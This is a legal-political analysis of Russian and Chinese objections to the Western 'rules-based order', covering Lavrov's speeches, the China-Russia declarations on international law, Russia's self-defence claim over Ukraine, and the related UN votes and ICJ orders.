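Lavrov has a point about how Western governments make accusations. In May 2021 the G7 foreign ministers spoke of Russian behaviour "threatening the rules-based international order". A government accused of violating Article 2(4) of the Charter can dispute the facts or the meaning of the text. A charge of threatening an order is much harder to answer, because nobody has said what would count as a defence. Germany's official definition of November 2019 does not solve this, because it lists kinds of rules rather than the rules themselves.

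Most of Lavrov's own examples, however, are published texts. He attacks the New Atlantic Charter that Biden and Boris Johnson issued on 10 June 2021, an international appeal on trust and security in cyberspace, the European Union's sanctions regimes and a decision by members of the chemical weapons treaty. His real objection is to who wrote them.

A rule can be valid without being written down, as customary law shows. Lavrov relies on an unwritten commitment in the same article. He says that the West assured the Soviet Union that NATO would not expand eastward, and he dismisses the reply that these were only spoken promises by citing a Russian tradition of handshake deals. A spoken promise can bind a state if the speaker intended a commitment. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland.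 But historians still argue about what Western leaders promised in 1990. Either way, Lavrov cannot consistently hold NATO to an undocumented promise and reject other people's rules because they are undocumented. The first claim therefore holds only in the modest sense that a government that invokes nothing but the "rules-based order" has not yet identified a breach of law.

### Rules made by a few

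Lavrov (2021), in *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's address at the General Debate*, conceded that no one could oppose rules as such, because the Charter is itself "a set of rules". But all countries approved the Charter, he said, and they should also agree any new norms at universal forums. He said Western governments prefer to gather several dozen like-minded states, settle a text and call the result multilateralism. His examples include the cyberspace appeal, a partnership on media freedom, the Franco-German Alliance for Multilateralism and Biden's planned Summit for Democracy, for which Washington would choose the guests. In the June article he also quoted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as saying that reluctant states must not be able to stop an "ambitious avant-garde".

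The UN's 51 original members did not include most of Africa or much of Asia, which were still under colonial rule. States that joined later had no say in the Charter's wording, but they accepted the text when they joined, whereas states outside the media freedom partnership never accepted its terms.

States may make any lawful commitments to one another. Lavrov's complaint has force only when they apply those commitments to outsiders. He describes one way this happens, in which members of an "appeal" or "partnership" decide among themselves who has offended, and the EU then imposes sanctions without going to the Security Council. He is describing a real practice in hostile terms. The sanctions may still be lawful, but the accused had no part in setting the standard.

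His most detailed example is weaker. It concerns the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them. In June 2018 Britain and its allies persuaded a special session of the treaty's members to let the organisation's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Lavrov said that they had flagrantly violated the treaty and had won with the votes of a minority of its members. Vylegzhanin and colleagues support the claim of a violation by arguing that the secretariat's work was technical, that the drafters had deliberately left out any power to assign blame, and that members who wanted to add one should have amended the treaty under Article XV. Russia's delegate also argued that attribution belongs to the Security Council.

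That is a respectable argument about how to read the treaty, but the other side had one too. The treaty requires its members to oversee compliance and lets them decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting. The vote was 82 to 24, which was enough, although the treaty had 193 parties. The argument about the Council is weak, because governments often name culprits, which is not a coercive measure. The Council had set up its own body to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia vetoed that body's renewal in 2017. Every party to the treaty could attend the special session and vote, so this was hardly a closed club. Lavrov's description better fits a French-led partnership against impunity for chemical attacks, which he also criticised.

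Russia has also had narrow majorities. In November 2019 it took its plan for a cybercrime treaty to the UN, where the enabling resolution passed by 88 votes to 58 with 34 abstentions, according to *Authoritarian International Law?* (Ginsburg 2020). That too was less than half of the UN's members. The General Assembly adopted the finished treaty without a vote in December 2024, which supports Lavrov's case better because it shows that universal forums can sometimes produce a text that every member will let pass.

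Lavrov's remedy does not quite match his principle either. In the September speech he promoted Putin's idea of a summit of the Security Council's five permanent members to discuss global stability. The Charter gives those five a special position, and the summit would break no rule. But a small group of powerful states would be discussing everyone else's security, and he had accused the West of holding that kind of meeting.

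### Rules that change with the case

Lavrov's favourite comparison is between Kosovo and Crimea. He says Western governments treat self-determination as absolute when it suits them. In his account, they recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia without a referendum and in violation of a Security Council resolution, but imposed sanctions when Crimeans voted in 2014 to join Russia. He also cites the Falkland Islands (he calls them the Malvinas), 12,000 kilometres from Britain, and the former colonies that Britain and France still hold despite UN resolutions and the opinions of the International Court of Justice.

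The charge about Kosovo is partly wrong on the law. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence had violated neither general international law nor Security Council Resolution 1244, though it did not rule on whether other states could lawfully recognise Kosovo. Kosovo's case also differs from Crimea's. NATO's bombing in 1999 had no Security Council authorisation, which counts seriously against the West, but no NATO state annexed Kosovo, and Kosovo declared independence only after almost nine years of UN administration. In Crimea, Russian troops took control first, a vote followed within weeks, and Russia annexed the territory two days after the vote.

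Russia's position also changed with the case. In its 2009 written statement to the Court on Kosovo, it argued that a people might secede without the parent state's consent only in extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack by that state threatening the people's existence. No such circumstances existed in Crimea. Lavrov's treatment of the Falklands is similarly inconsistent. All but three of the islanders who voted in a 2013 referendum chose to remain British, but he sets their wishes aside because the islands are far from Britain, though distance is not a legal test. His reference to the Court is much stronger, because in 2019 it advised that Britain was obliged to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, as rapidly as possible.

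Some of Lavrov's other examples concern agreements that the United States left. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 under their own exit clauses. The withdrawals may have been reckless, but using an exit clause does not rewrite a rule. Lavrov had good grounds to complain about the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement, because the UN Security Council had endorsed it. But the agreement was a set of political commitments that Washington never treated as a treaty, so he was defending the sort of non-binding arrangement that Germany includes in the "rules-based order".

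The Middle East is Lavrov's best case against the United States, though not against "the West". He complained in 2019 that Washington openly refused to carry out unanimous Security Council resolutions on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Two months earlier, on 23 July, the American envoy Jason Greenblatt had told the Council that the conflict would not end by reference to inconclusive law. Germany's ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, replied that international law was "not an à la carte menu" and that his country considered the resolutions binding. He was making Lavrov's point in legal terms, although Germany was among the most enthusiastic users of the phrase "rules-based order". The exchange appears in *Rules-Based Order vs International Law?*, a later book version of Talmon's work on German practice.

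The charge of double standards is therefore fair against several Western governments and equally fair against Russia. It concerns conduct, so it would remain even if everyone stopped saying "rules-based order". Dugard accepts that states devoted to "international law" are hypocrites too, but thinks vague rules make special treatment easier to excuse. He has in mind American protection of Israel.

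### Whether the order is meant to replace the Charter

Lavrov's fourth claim, that there is a plan to supplant the UN, is the most serious, and he has the least evidence for it. He noted that the New Atlantic Charter does not mention the UN, whereas the 1941 original had Soviet support and helped to inspire the UN Charter. But Biden and Johnson also endorsed sovereignty, territorial integrity and the peaceful settlement of disputes in the new text. These are all UN Charter principles, so the failure to mention the UN is weak evidence of such a plan.

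Western governments answer that the order includes the Charter. Michael Roth, the German minister who defined the phrase in 2019, said that the rules-based order and international law "complement each other". His examples of the non-binding part included paying UN contributions promptly and working together in groups of friends. On this view, soft norms are ordinary diplomacy. States use them where a treaty would take too long or no parliament would ratify one, and nobody goes to court over them. Russia uses them as well. The 2016 Declaration is non-binding, and in September 2021 Lavrov asked the UN for uniform norms of responsible state behaviour in the use of information technology. In 2019, however, he had told the General Assembly that he wanted legally binding agreements on the subject (UN News, 2019).

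More surprisingly, Vylegzhanin and colleagues accept much of this reply, though four of the five work at the foreign ministry's university in Moscow, which trains Russia's diplomats. They accept the phrase if it means an order based primarily on binding law, but also on non-binding rules that states have mutually accepted in organisations, conferences and political agreements. That is close to Roth's definition. However, they want users of the phrase to keep the two kinds of rule distinct, so that no state or bloc can impose its values on others by presenting them as rules.

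Their history of the term also weakens the claim that it is a Western plot. In 2004 Ireland's foreign minister, Brian Cowen, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that small states without military power had to rely on a strong rules-based system. Dominica's foreign minister used the phrase at the General Assembly in 2007 to describe a system founded on the UN. In 2009 South Africa's delegate Dire Tladi, now a judge of the International Court of Justice, called international law a tool for creating a rules-based system. The five Russians note that China has used the term too. They still consider it legally "spineless", since it does not appear in the Charter and the Court does not rely on it. They warn that the wrong reading of it would erode the established ways of making law and raise the risk of a third world war. The first fear is reasonable, but they offer little to support the second.

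Talmon (2019), in *Rules-based order v. international law?*, fears that without a requirement of consent, a few Western governments could impose an "order of the strong," or a majority of governments could dictate law to the rest. States that reject the "rules" would then lawfully ignore them, and observers might conclude that international law is optional. The danger is real, but Talmon overstates the role of consent when he describes law as needing the consent of each state. A customary rule can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it, as long as that state did not object while the rule was forming.

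Dugard comes closest to Lavrov. He concludes that the "rules-based order" is an alternative regime outside international law. He doubts that the International Court of Justice could decide an ordinary case on a rule of that order, because the rule would come from no recognised source of law. He also considers the objection that modern law is fluid and that states rely on resolutions and standards that are not strictly binding. He answers that values such as open trade or democratic governance may help a judge interpret a rule but are not themselves rules. This is persuasive about the values, but less so about the technical standards and cyber norms that "rules-based order" also covers, because their content is quite definite.

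None of this establishes the intention that Lavrov alleges. He and Talmon also share a better-founded worry that officials who habitually say "rules" when they mean "law", whatever their intent, make it easier for others to treat legal obligations as political preferences.

### China at Anchorage

China's main public contribution came on 18 March 2021, at a meeting with the new Biden administration in Anchorage, Alaska. Antony Blinken opened by promising to strengthen the rules-based order, and said the alternative was "a world in which might makes right". He then said that China's actions in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, its cyberattacks on the United States and its economic pressure on US allies all threatened that order, and so were "not merely internal matters" (Blinken and Sullivan, *Joint Summit Remarks*, 2021).

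Blinken was using the phrase "rules-based order" to make an argument that a lawyer would base on a treaty. A state's treatment of its own people is an international matter if it has accepted obligations on the subject, and China has joined conventions on torture, genocide and racial discrimination. It had also signed a declaration on Hong Kong with Britain, which both countries registered at the UN. Blinken cited none of these agreements, which made his argument easier to reject.

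Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, replied that China upheld the "United Nations-centered international system" and an order underpinned by international law, "not what is advocated by a small number of countries". He said that neither the United States nor the West represented world opinion, and he doubted that most countries would accept rules made by a few people as the basis of the international order. He objected to American "long-arm jurisdiction" and called the United States the champion in launching cyberattacks. He also said that Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan were parts of China and that other countries should not interfere in them.

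Yang made a simpler case than Lavrov, arguing about numbers and representation without accusing Washington of plotting to supplant the Charter. He said China does not believe in invading other countries, although it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Wang Yi, who was also at Anchorage, used similar language in the Security Council that May, saying that rules were not the "privilege of a few" and that everyone must write them.

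Wang and Lavrov met in China four days after Anchorage. The European Union had just imposed sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, as RFE/RL reported, so both ministers now had a grievance against it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of China and Russia* (2021), issued on 23 March, is short and fairly mild. The ministers reaffirmed the 2016 Declaration, supported a summit of the five permanent members, and denied that there is a single model of democracy. They also said that human rights, which the 2016 text does not mention, are universal, and objected to their use as a pretext for interference.

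Russia and China did not yet mention the "rules-based order" in their 2021 joint text, although Yang had attacked it by name five days earlier and Lavrov had been doing so for two years. They referred only to a world order formed "in accordance with international law". Beijing may have wanted to keep a phrase that its own officials sometimes used, or the two sides may have kept to language they had already agreed on.

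### Iran and the Group of Friends

By then Lavrov had taken the 2016 text to another partner. In Moscow on 16 June 2020 he and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, signed a thirteen-point declaration on the promotion of international law. The English version is Tasnim's *Iran, Russia Issue Declaration on Promotion of International Law*, from an Iranian news agency. It follows the Chinese-Russian model closely, with some telling changes. The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence are gone, as is the law of the sea, whose main convention Iran has signed but never ratified. States have an equal right to create and enforce the law, but the claim to interpret it on an equal footing has disappeared, at least in English. (The translator also turned the immunity of states into their "impunity".)

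The additions suit a country under heavy American pressure. Lavrov and Zarif wrote that unilateral sanctions hurt the most vulnerable people and obstruct human rights. They rejected unfounded accusations of terrorism against other states' official institutions, probably thinking of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Washington had listed as a terrorist organisation in 2019. They asserted permanent sovereignty over natural resources. In point 12 they rejected "concepts that seek to undermine the international order based upon international law". They did not use the phrase "rules-based order", but anyone who had followed Lavrov's speeches would have recognised the reference.

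Point 5 could matter most for covert attacks. It treats any effort to undermine or destabilise a state or its institutions, "in any shape or under any pretext", as unlawful intervention, which is broader than anything in the 2016 Declaration. Neither minister applied it to computing, but a government could plausibly invoke it against the sabotage of a state laboratory without first proving an attempt at regime change. It fits the sabotage of a private company's data centre less well. It also goes beyond accepted law, under which intervention must be coercive to be unlawful, and China did not sign it. The ministers repeated the ban on armed force and the condemnation of unilateral interventions, and again left out self-defence.

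The position reached more governments through the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations. In March 2021 a letter seen by Reuters, whose report MalaysiaNow (2021) carried, named sixteen states and the Palestinians as founders and said that they would push back against unilateral sanctions and the use or threat of force. They launched the group in New York on 6 July. The website of the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations lists eighteen members:

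| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Mali, Zimbabwe |
| Americas | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Venezuela |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, Iran, Laos, North Korea, Palestine, Syria |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia |

Angola and Cambodia were founders but are not on the list. Equatorial Guinea, Mali and Zimbabwe were not among the founders in the letter.

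The Diplomat's *Unmasking the ‘Group of Friends in Defense of the United Nations Charter’* (2024) describes the group as a coalition of mostly repressive governments that undermines the UN's principles. It also suggests that Beijing started the group, although China's account gives Venezuela a leading role. The members' records give grounds for the first charge. North Korea has spent years under Council sanctions for its nuclear weapons, and the Syrian government of the time had used chemical weapons. But many members also face American sanctions or threats, so they have an obvious reason to want rules against both. They were still using the group for this in September 2025, when they issued a special declaration on the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities alongside the *Political declaration of the seventh ministerial meeting* (2025).

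The group objects to rules made by small numbers of states, but it has only eighteen members, fewer than the "several dozen" in the Western groupings that Lavrov mocks. One fair distinction is that it does not impose its texts on anyone. It is also an informal group of friends of the kind that Roth listed, so it belongs to the rules-based order by Germany's definition.

Milder versions of the argument have won wider support. On 1 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa endorsed a system "based on international law and the UN Charter" in the joint statement of BRICS (2021). Less than three months earlier India had joined the United States, Japan and Australia in supporting a rules-based order rooted in international law, so it evidently saw no need to choose between the two phrases. In February 2026 China, speaking at the UN for a different body, the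 Group of Friends of Global Governance, called the Charter the cornerstone of the international order. The group had 49 members according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Many more governments will readily endorse the Charter than want to join a campaign with Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Authoritarian international law

Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes an accusation like Lavrov's, but against authoritarian governments. He defines authoritarian international law as legal rhetoric, practices and rules designed to extend the survival and reach of authoritarian rule. He assumes that all leaders want to stay in office. An elected leader has to satisfy a large part of the public, while an autocrat depends on fewer people and must control what everyone else knows. Autocrats therefore want flexible commitments, negotiated settlements instead of court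 rulings, and help against their opponents abroad.

The main evidence comes from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body that China and Russia lead. Its members agreed in 2001 to fight the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. Separatism and extremism were new concepts in international law, and later treaties widened the definitions from acts to "ideology and practice". Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to hand over people wanted for political offences, but often not when another treaty requires the state to prosecute or extradite them. The members removed this protection for people accused of separatism or extremism by making both treaty crimes. Ginsburg reports that after the 2009 riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, Kyrgyzstan detained organisers of a protest against China, while Kazakhstan and Russia extradited suspects and dissidents.

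Here a few like-minded states wrote vague new rules outside the UN and used them against people who had no say in them. This is close to what Lavrov says about the West, except that these states put their rules into binding treaties. Ginsburg also reads the 2016 Declaration as more than a return to old-fashioned sovereignty, because by then authoritarian governments had learned to use legal language to reinforce one another. In his view, Russia and China add their own norms on top of the existing system and do not want to replace it, which also fairly describes what Western governments do with soft law.

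Ginsburg's critics question how distinctive this is. Hurd (2020) replies in *Legal Games* that democracies and autocracies both use law to pursue their goals. The reply *Imperial Overstretch of International Law* adds that the law on force relies on very undemocratic institutions, above all the Security Council. Ginsburg's own categories are compatible with both points. He describes a large class of rules, between pro-democratic and authoritarian law, that favour neither kind of government. The ban on force belongs in this class because it protects democracies and autocracies equally.

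The motives of Russia and China do not settle whether their legal argument is correct. *Rules-Based Order vs International Law?* makes this point about Syria, which asked the Council in March 2019 to discuss the American recognition of Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. Heusgen called the request deeply cynical, given the Syrian government's own crimes. That did not answer it legally, because a state that has itself broken the law keeps its right under the Charter to complain. The sound part of Lavrov's case is that a state has broken the law only if someone can point to a legal rule that binds it, and this is true whoever says it. But a government also needs other states to listen when it protests, and Russia made that less likely by invading Ukraine five months after Lavrov's hashtag speech.

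## 2022 to 2025: War in Ukraine and the second declaration

On 4 February 2022, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing, Putin and Xi issued a long joint statement there on the state of the world. Its best-known line, in the English text *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (2022), is that friendship between the two states "has no limits". Russia invaded Ukraine twenty days later.

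The presidents did not mention Ukraine. They opposed further enlargement of NATO, and China supported Russia's proposals for binding security guarantees in Europe, which would have kept Ukraine out of the alliance. They also wrote that no state should ensure its own security at the expense of others. Russian diplomats call this "indivisible security" and use it to argue that a neighbour's choice of allies can wrong Russia. In the English version the presidents want "universal, comprehensive, indivisible and lasting security", but in the Chinese version they use Xi's formula of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. The Chinese text describes security as "indivisible" only in a later passage on the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

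In the statement, Russia and China promised to resist attempts to replace accepted arrangements with "rules elaborated in private by certain nations or blocs of nations". Lavrov had made the same complaint in 2021, but the statement still did not use the phrase "rules-based order". The two countries also criticised a minority of states that "resort to force", while Russia had more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine. Whatever Xi knew of Russia's plan, the statement provides no legal ground for the invasion, because a neighbour's choice of allies is not an armed attack.

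### Russia's case under Article 51

Russia claimed self-defence. On 24 February its ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, sent the Secretary-General the text of Putin's address from that morning as notice of measures under Article 51. The Russian Federation (2022) made its legal case most clearly in a six-page document sent to the International Court of Justice on 7 March, with the address attached.

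Russia justified the invasion partly as collective self-defence. Putin said that the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, had asked for help, and that Russia was carrying out treaties of mutual assistance with them. Russia's parliament had ratified those treaties on 22 February, one day after Putin recognised the two territories as states. Article 51 of the UN Charter covers an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations", but neither territory was a member, and hardly any other government regarded them as states.

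Russia therefore had to show that the two regions had been entitled to leave Ukraine. Nebenzia relied on a passage in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which both governments had endorsed in the first sentence of the 2016 Declaration. The passage protects the territorial integrity of states that respect self-determination and so have a government "representing the whole people". He said Ukraine's government had not met this description since what he called the coup of 2014. Some lawyers infer from the passage that a people may secede as a last resort, but only under extreme oppression, and Russia itself had argued for a very strict test in the Kosovo proceedings of 2009. Even a lawful secession in the Donbas would not have justified an advance on Kyiv, because force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

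Putin also claimed to be defending Russia. He said that the West had not left Russia "any other option for defending Russia and our people" and that NATO's military machine was approaching the border. He added that a clash with hostile forces in Ukraine was inevitable and that those forces wanted nuclear weapons. He did not point to any attack that Ukraine or NATO was about to launch. This is an argument for preventive self-defence, and it is weaker than the one Israel made after Osirak, because Israel could point to a particular reactor and a date when it might start working.

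In the address, Putin said the operation's purpose was to protect people from "abuse and genocide" by Kyiv. Two weeks later, Russia told the Court that such remarks described only the "general humanitarian environment" and that the operation's legal basis was Article 51 and customary law. Russia had a procedural reason to say this, because Ukraine had by then sued it under the Genocide Convention.

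### The votes in the General Assembly

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion on 25 February, while China abstained. The matter then moved to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 2 March the Assembly adopted the resolution "Aggression against Ukraine" by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. It deplored the aggression "in the strongest terms" and demanded an immediate end to the use of force and a complete, unconditional withdrawal, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. China, India, Cuba and Nicaragua abstained. PBS's *U.N. Assembly votes to demand that Russia stops the war in Ukraine* described the Cuban and Nicaraguan abstentions as surprises. Cuba's ambassador blamed the crisis on American determination to keep expanding NATO.

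A year later the Assembly again demanded Russia's withdrawal by a similar vote of 141 to 7, with 32 abstentions, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly calls for immediate end to war in Ukraine*. China abstained again, while Mali and Nicaragua joined the opponents. All seven governments that voted against are listed as members of the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations.

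These resolutions are not binding, but they are good evidence of how states understand the law. A large majority of states called the invasion aggression after hearing Russia's claim of self-defence. China's abstention shows that it was unwilling either to condemn its partner or to endorse Russia's reading of Article 51. It does not show that China accepted the claim.

### The order of 16 March 2022

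Ukraine had few ways to bring the invasion before a court, because Russia does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But both countries were parties to the Genocide Convention, which lets the Court settle disputes about that treaty. On 26 February Ukraine argued that Russia was using a false accusation of genocide as a reason for war, and asked the Court for an urgent order. Russia replied that the Convention does not regulate the use of force, and did not attend the hearing.

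The International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention* (2022) explains why the judges granted the request. They had no evidence to support the allegation of genocide. They also doubted that the Convention authorises one state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish genocide, because a state that suspects genocide can go to the UN or the Court. Ukraine therefore had a plausible right not to suffer military operations launched for that purpose. On Article 51, they said only that one dispute can fall under more than one treaty, so Russia could not end the case by invoking the Charter.

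The International Court of Justice (2022) voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The order was binding, but Russia ignored it. Vice-President Kirill Gevorgian of Russia and Judge Xue Hanqin of China dissented. They also voted against a measure covering armed groups under Russian control, but all the judges backed an instruction to both sides not to aggravate the dispute, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

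Although Xue voted against the first two measures, she supported the call for an end to the military operations in her declaration, which the blog post *UKRAINE v. RUSSIAN FEDERATION* (2022) reproduces. She argued that the two measures had no link to any right Ukraine could claim under the Genocide Convention, because she saw the real dispute as one about force and the recognition of states. The Court later moved partly towards this view. In February 2024 it held that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that Russia's use of force breached the Convention, though it could still decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide. It has therefore never ruled on whether Russia was acting in self-defence.

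### Whether the invasion discredits the argument

Russia kept presenting itself as a defender of the Charter, which its critics found absurd. When Lavrov chaired a Council debate on multilateral cooperation in July 2024, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, accused Russia of hypocrisy for calling such a meeting while "wilfully and flagrantly violating" the Charter's core principles. Critics have made the same complaint about every joint text since. Euromaidan Press' *Putin and Xi signed "multipolar world" declaration* called the principles in the statement of 20 May 2026 a repudiation of what Russia is doing in Ukraine. On the night of 23 May, a few days after that summit, Russia launched 600 drones and 90 missiles at Kyiv, according to China Observers' *What the Latest China-Russia Summit Means for Ukraine*.

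The objection is that the joint position limits every state except the great powers that proclaim it. Russia annexed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, the clearest violation of territorial integrity in Europe for decades. It insists that only the Security Council may authorise force or impose sanctions, but it can veto any such measure against itself. It also decides for itself what counts as self-defence, and its interpretation is loose enough to cover a full invasion. The objection applies to China too, even though it abstained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China-Russia-Ukraine* (2025) cites Ukrainian intelligence data on how much China contributes materially to Russia's war.

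Even if all of this is true, the ban on force that Russia violated still binds states, because they accepted the UN Charter. A government that bombed a Russian laboratory, for example, could not defend itself in law by citing Russia's actions in Ukraine. The International Court of Justice said in the Nicaragua case of 1986 that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the state's behaviour confirms the rule. Russia did this in 2022. It never argued that states are free to conquer their neighbours, and the 141 governments that condemned it relied on the same Charter it was quoting. The Toda Peace Institute's *What the Sino-Russian Declaration Exposes* takes a similar view of the 2026 statement. It argues that, whether or not Russia and China are sincere, what matters is whether the UN still has the authority and the means to uphold the Charter.

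That reply protects the rule but does much less to protect Russia's interpretation of it. If Moscow objected to a preventive strike on the ground that Article 51 requires an actual or imminent armed attack, the attacker could quote Russia's own notification of February 2022, in which Putin justified force by a danger that was still developing. Because the notification is a formal legal claim, it is evidence of what Russia thinks self-defence allows, and this harms Russia's position more than a charge of hypocrisy would. China has made no such claim about Ukraine and could raise the same objection with less in its record to contradict it.

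### Where China and Russia differ

The clearest legal difference between China and Russia is over territorial integrity. China's twelve-point position paper on the war, published in February 2023, begins with respect for the sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity of all countries. China has not recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea or of the four regions taken in 2022. Lavrov (2025) argues in *The UN Charter Should Become the Legal Foundation of a Multipolar World* that others must respect a state's territorial integrity only if its government represents its entire population, and that Kyiv has not represented the people of Crimea, the Donbas or "Novorossiya" since 2014.

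China would be taking a serious risk if it accepted Russia's argument about Donetsk and Luhansk. Foreign critics could easily say that Beijing does not represent the Tibetans or the Uyghurs, let alone the people of Taiwan, who have never lived under its government. Before she became a judge, Xue represented China as counsel in the Kosovo proceedings of 2009, where she told the Court that self-determination does not give part of a sovereign state's population a right to secede. That is the standard position of Chinese international lawyers, and it rules out Russia's argument.

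The two governments avoid the problem by saying that states must observe the Charter's principles in their entirety and as a connected whole. Lavrov gave a 2023 article almost exactly that title, and the wording appears again in the 2024 joint statement. Russia uses the phrase to mean that nobody may invoke Ukraine's territorial integrity without also considering self-determination. China can agree to the same words and mean that Ukraine's territory matters but so do Russia's security concerns, and neither government has to say which principle prevails.

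Their interests in existing institutions differ as well. China is the world's largest exporter and pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, so it has much to lose if these institutions break down. The two governments support a trading system centred on the World Trade Organization in each of their joint statements, but that system matters more to China than to heavily sanctioned Russia. Lavrov complains that Westerners hold the key posts in the UN Secretariat and calls this insulting to the world's majority. China has mostly worked to gain influence inside the UN and to attach its own initiatives to it.

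*A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, compares the texts of 2022 to 2025 and finds that Chinese terms and initiatives dominate them. It also notes that in March 2023 Putin and Xi declared that nuclear powers must not deploy nuclear weapons outside their own territory, yet within days Russia moved to station some in Belarus, and China made no significant protest. PISM concludes that both sides treat such differences as normal because distrust of the United States matters more to them. This seems right, and it suggests that China would more readily support a Russian legal complaint than criticise a Russian violation.

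### How the wording hardened

Lavrov's language became harsher after the war began. In a November 2022 message to Russian international lawyers, he called the "rule-based order" a "neocolonial concept" that gave cover to aggressive Western steps, according to TASS's *Lavrov laces into West's schemes at undermining international law*. By March 2023, Putin and Xi had also used the term in a joint text, although their foreign ministers had avoided it two years earlier. In the text, which Dai and Nebenzia (2023) sent to the UN on behalf of China and Russia in *Letter dated 28 March 2023*, the presidents called attempts to replace the recognised principles of international law with a "rules-based order" unacceptable.

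The presidents were vaguer about Ukraine. They wrote that states must observe the UN Charter, respect the "legitimate security concerns of all countries" and stop prolonging the fighting, and they opposed sanctions that bypassed the Security Council. They did not say who had started the war. They also called for an objective investigation of the September 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines, but did not specify which legal rule the unknown saboteurs had broken.

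The May 2024 statement was more accusatory. In an unofficial English version, Russia and China (2024) wrote that states accustomed to "hegemonism and power politics" were trying to undermine the order based on international law and replace it with a "rules-based order". They now traced the Ukrainian crisis to "root causes", a Russian expression that usually refers to NATO's enlargement. They also objected to coercive measures that "maliciously curb the development of artificial intelligence" in particular states, evidently meaning American export controls on chips.

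Lavrov took the same case to the Security Council, where Russia's turn in the rotating presidency let him choose the topic. In April 2023 he chaired a debate on defending the principles of the Charter. At the July 2024 debate, described in UN News' *Polarised Security Council debates meaning of multilateralism*, he summed up the "rules-based order" as "Rule America" and said that Washington demanded obedience from its allies even against their own interests. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, replied that Russia was buying weapons from North Korea in violation of the Council's own resolutions, some of which Russia had voted for. Citing this specific breach was more effective than defending the phrase would have been, because it relied on the kind of law that Lavrov said he respected.

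China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a more careful argument than Lavrov. He said advocates of the "rules-based international order" wanted a parallel system outside international law, one that would legitimize "double standards and exceptions". The German lawyer Stefan Talmon has a similar worry that does not depend on any theory about American domination.

In a February 2025 article, Lavrov noted that Marco Rubio, the incoming US Secretary of State, had told the Senate that the postwar order was obsolete and had become a weapon against American interests. Lavrov concluded that Washington now rejected both the UN system and the "rules-based order". He was right that the new administration had little use for the phrase. Russia and China had developed their joint position in response to Western governments that claimed to speak for a shared set of rules, and it fits less well against a government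 that openly puts its own interests first. The UN Charter is more useful against such a government than criticism of vague terminology.

### The 2025 Declaration

Xi was in Moscow from 7 to 10 May 2025 for the eightieth anniversary of the victory over Nazi Germany. On 8 May he and Putin signed a general political statement, which Friends of Socialist China published in machine translation in *China and Russia will always remember the just feats*. According to the same website, the two leaders also watched officials exchange more than twenty other documents, including a new declaration on international law. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC and Russia Operationalize Strategic Partnership* describes the summit as a move from symbolic agreement to practical coordination in fields including legal standards.

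China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text as *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). It has 24 paragraphs, compared with ten in the 2016 Declaration. The two governments reiterate the 2016 Declaration in paragraph 1, so it still stands, but they rewrote much of its text.

| Subject | 2016 Declaration | 2025 Declaration |
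|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Para 1: the Charter, the Friendly Relations Declaration and the Five Principles | Paras 1 and 3: the same, with the main principles now listed by name, including territorial integrity and self-determination |
| Making and interpreting law | Para 2: an equal right to make, interpret and apply it | Paras 2, 4 and 5: the same right, plus a role for BRICS and similar groups, and no treaty obligations for third states without consent |
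| Force | Para 3: condemnation of "unilateral military interventions" | Para 6: the same, except for self-defence and Council mandates |
| Non-intervention | Para 4: condemnation of interference aimed at changing governments | Paras 7 and 9: condemnation of any interference, "in particular" for that aim; a free choice of political system |
| Settling disputes | Para 5: only by agreed means | Para 10: almost unchanged |
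| Double standards and sanctions | Para 6: "unilateral sanctions" as the example | Paras 8 and 11: a separate clause on sanctions; the "rules-based order" named as a false pretence |
| Terrorism | Para 7: collective action under international law | Para 12: unchanged |
| Immunity | Para 8: one general sentence on states, property and officials | Paras 13 to 15: central bank assets, detailed immunity for officials, mutual protection from prosecution |
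| Law of the sea | Para 9: consistent application of the 1982 Convention | Para 18: almost unchanged |
| New subjects | None | Paras 16, 17 and 19 to 22: arms control, space, biological weapons, climate, plastic waste, cyberspace and AI |
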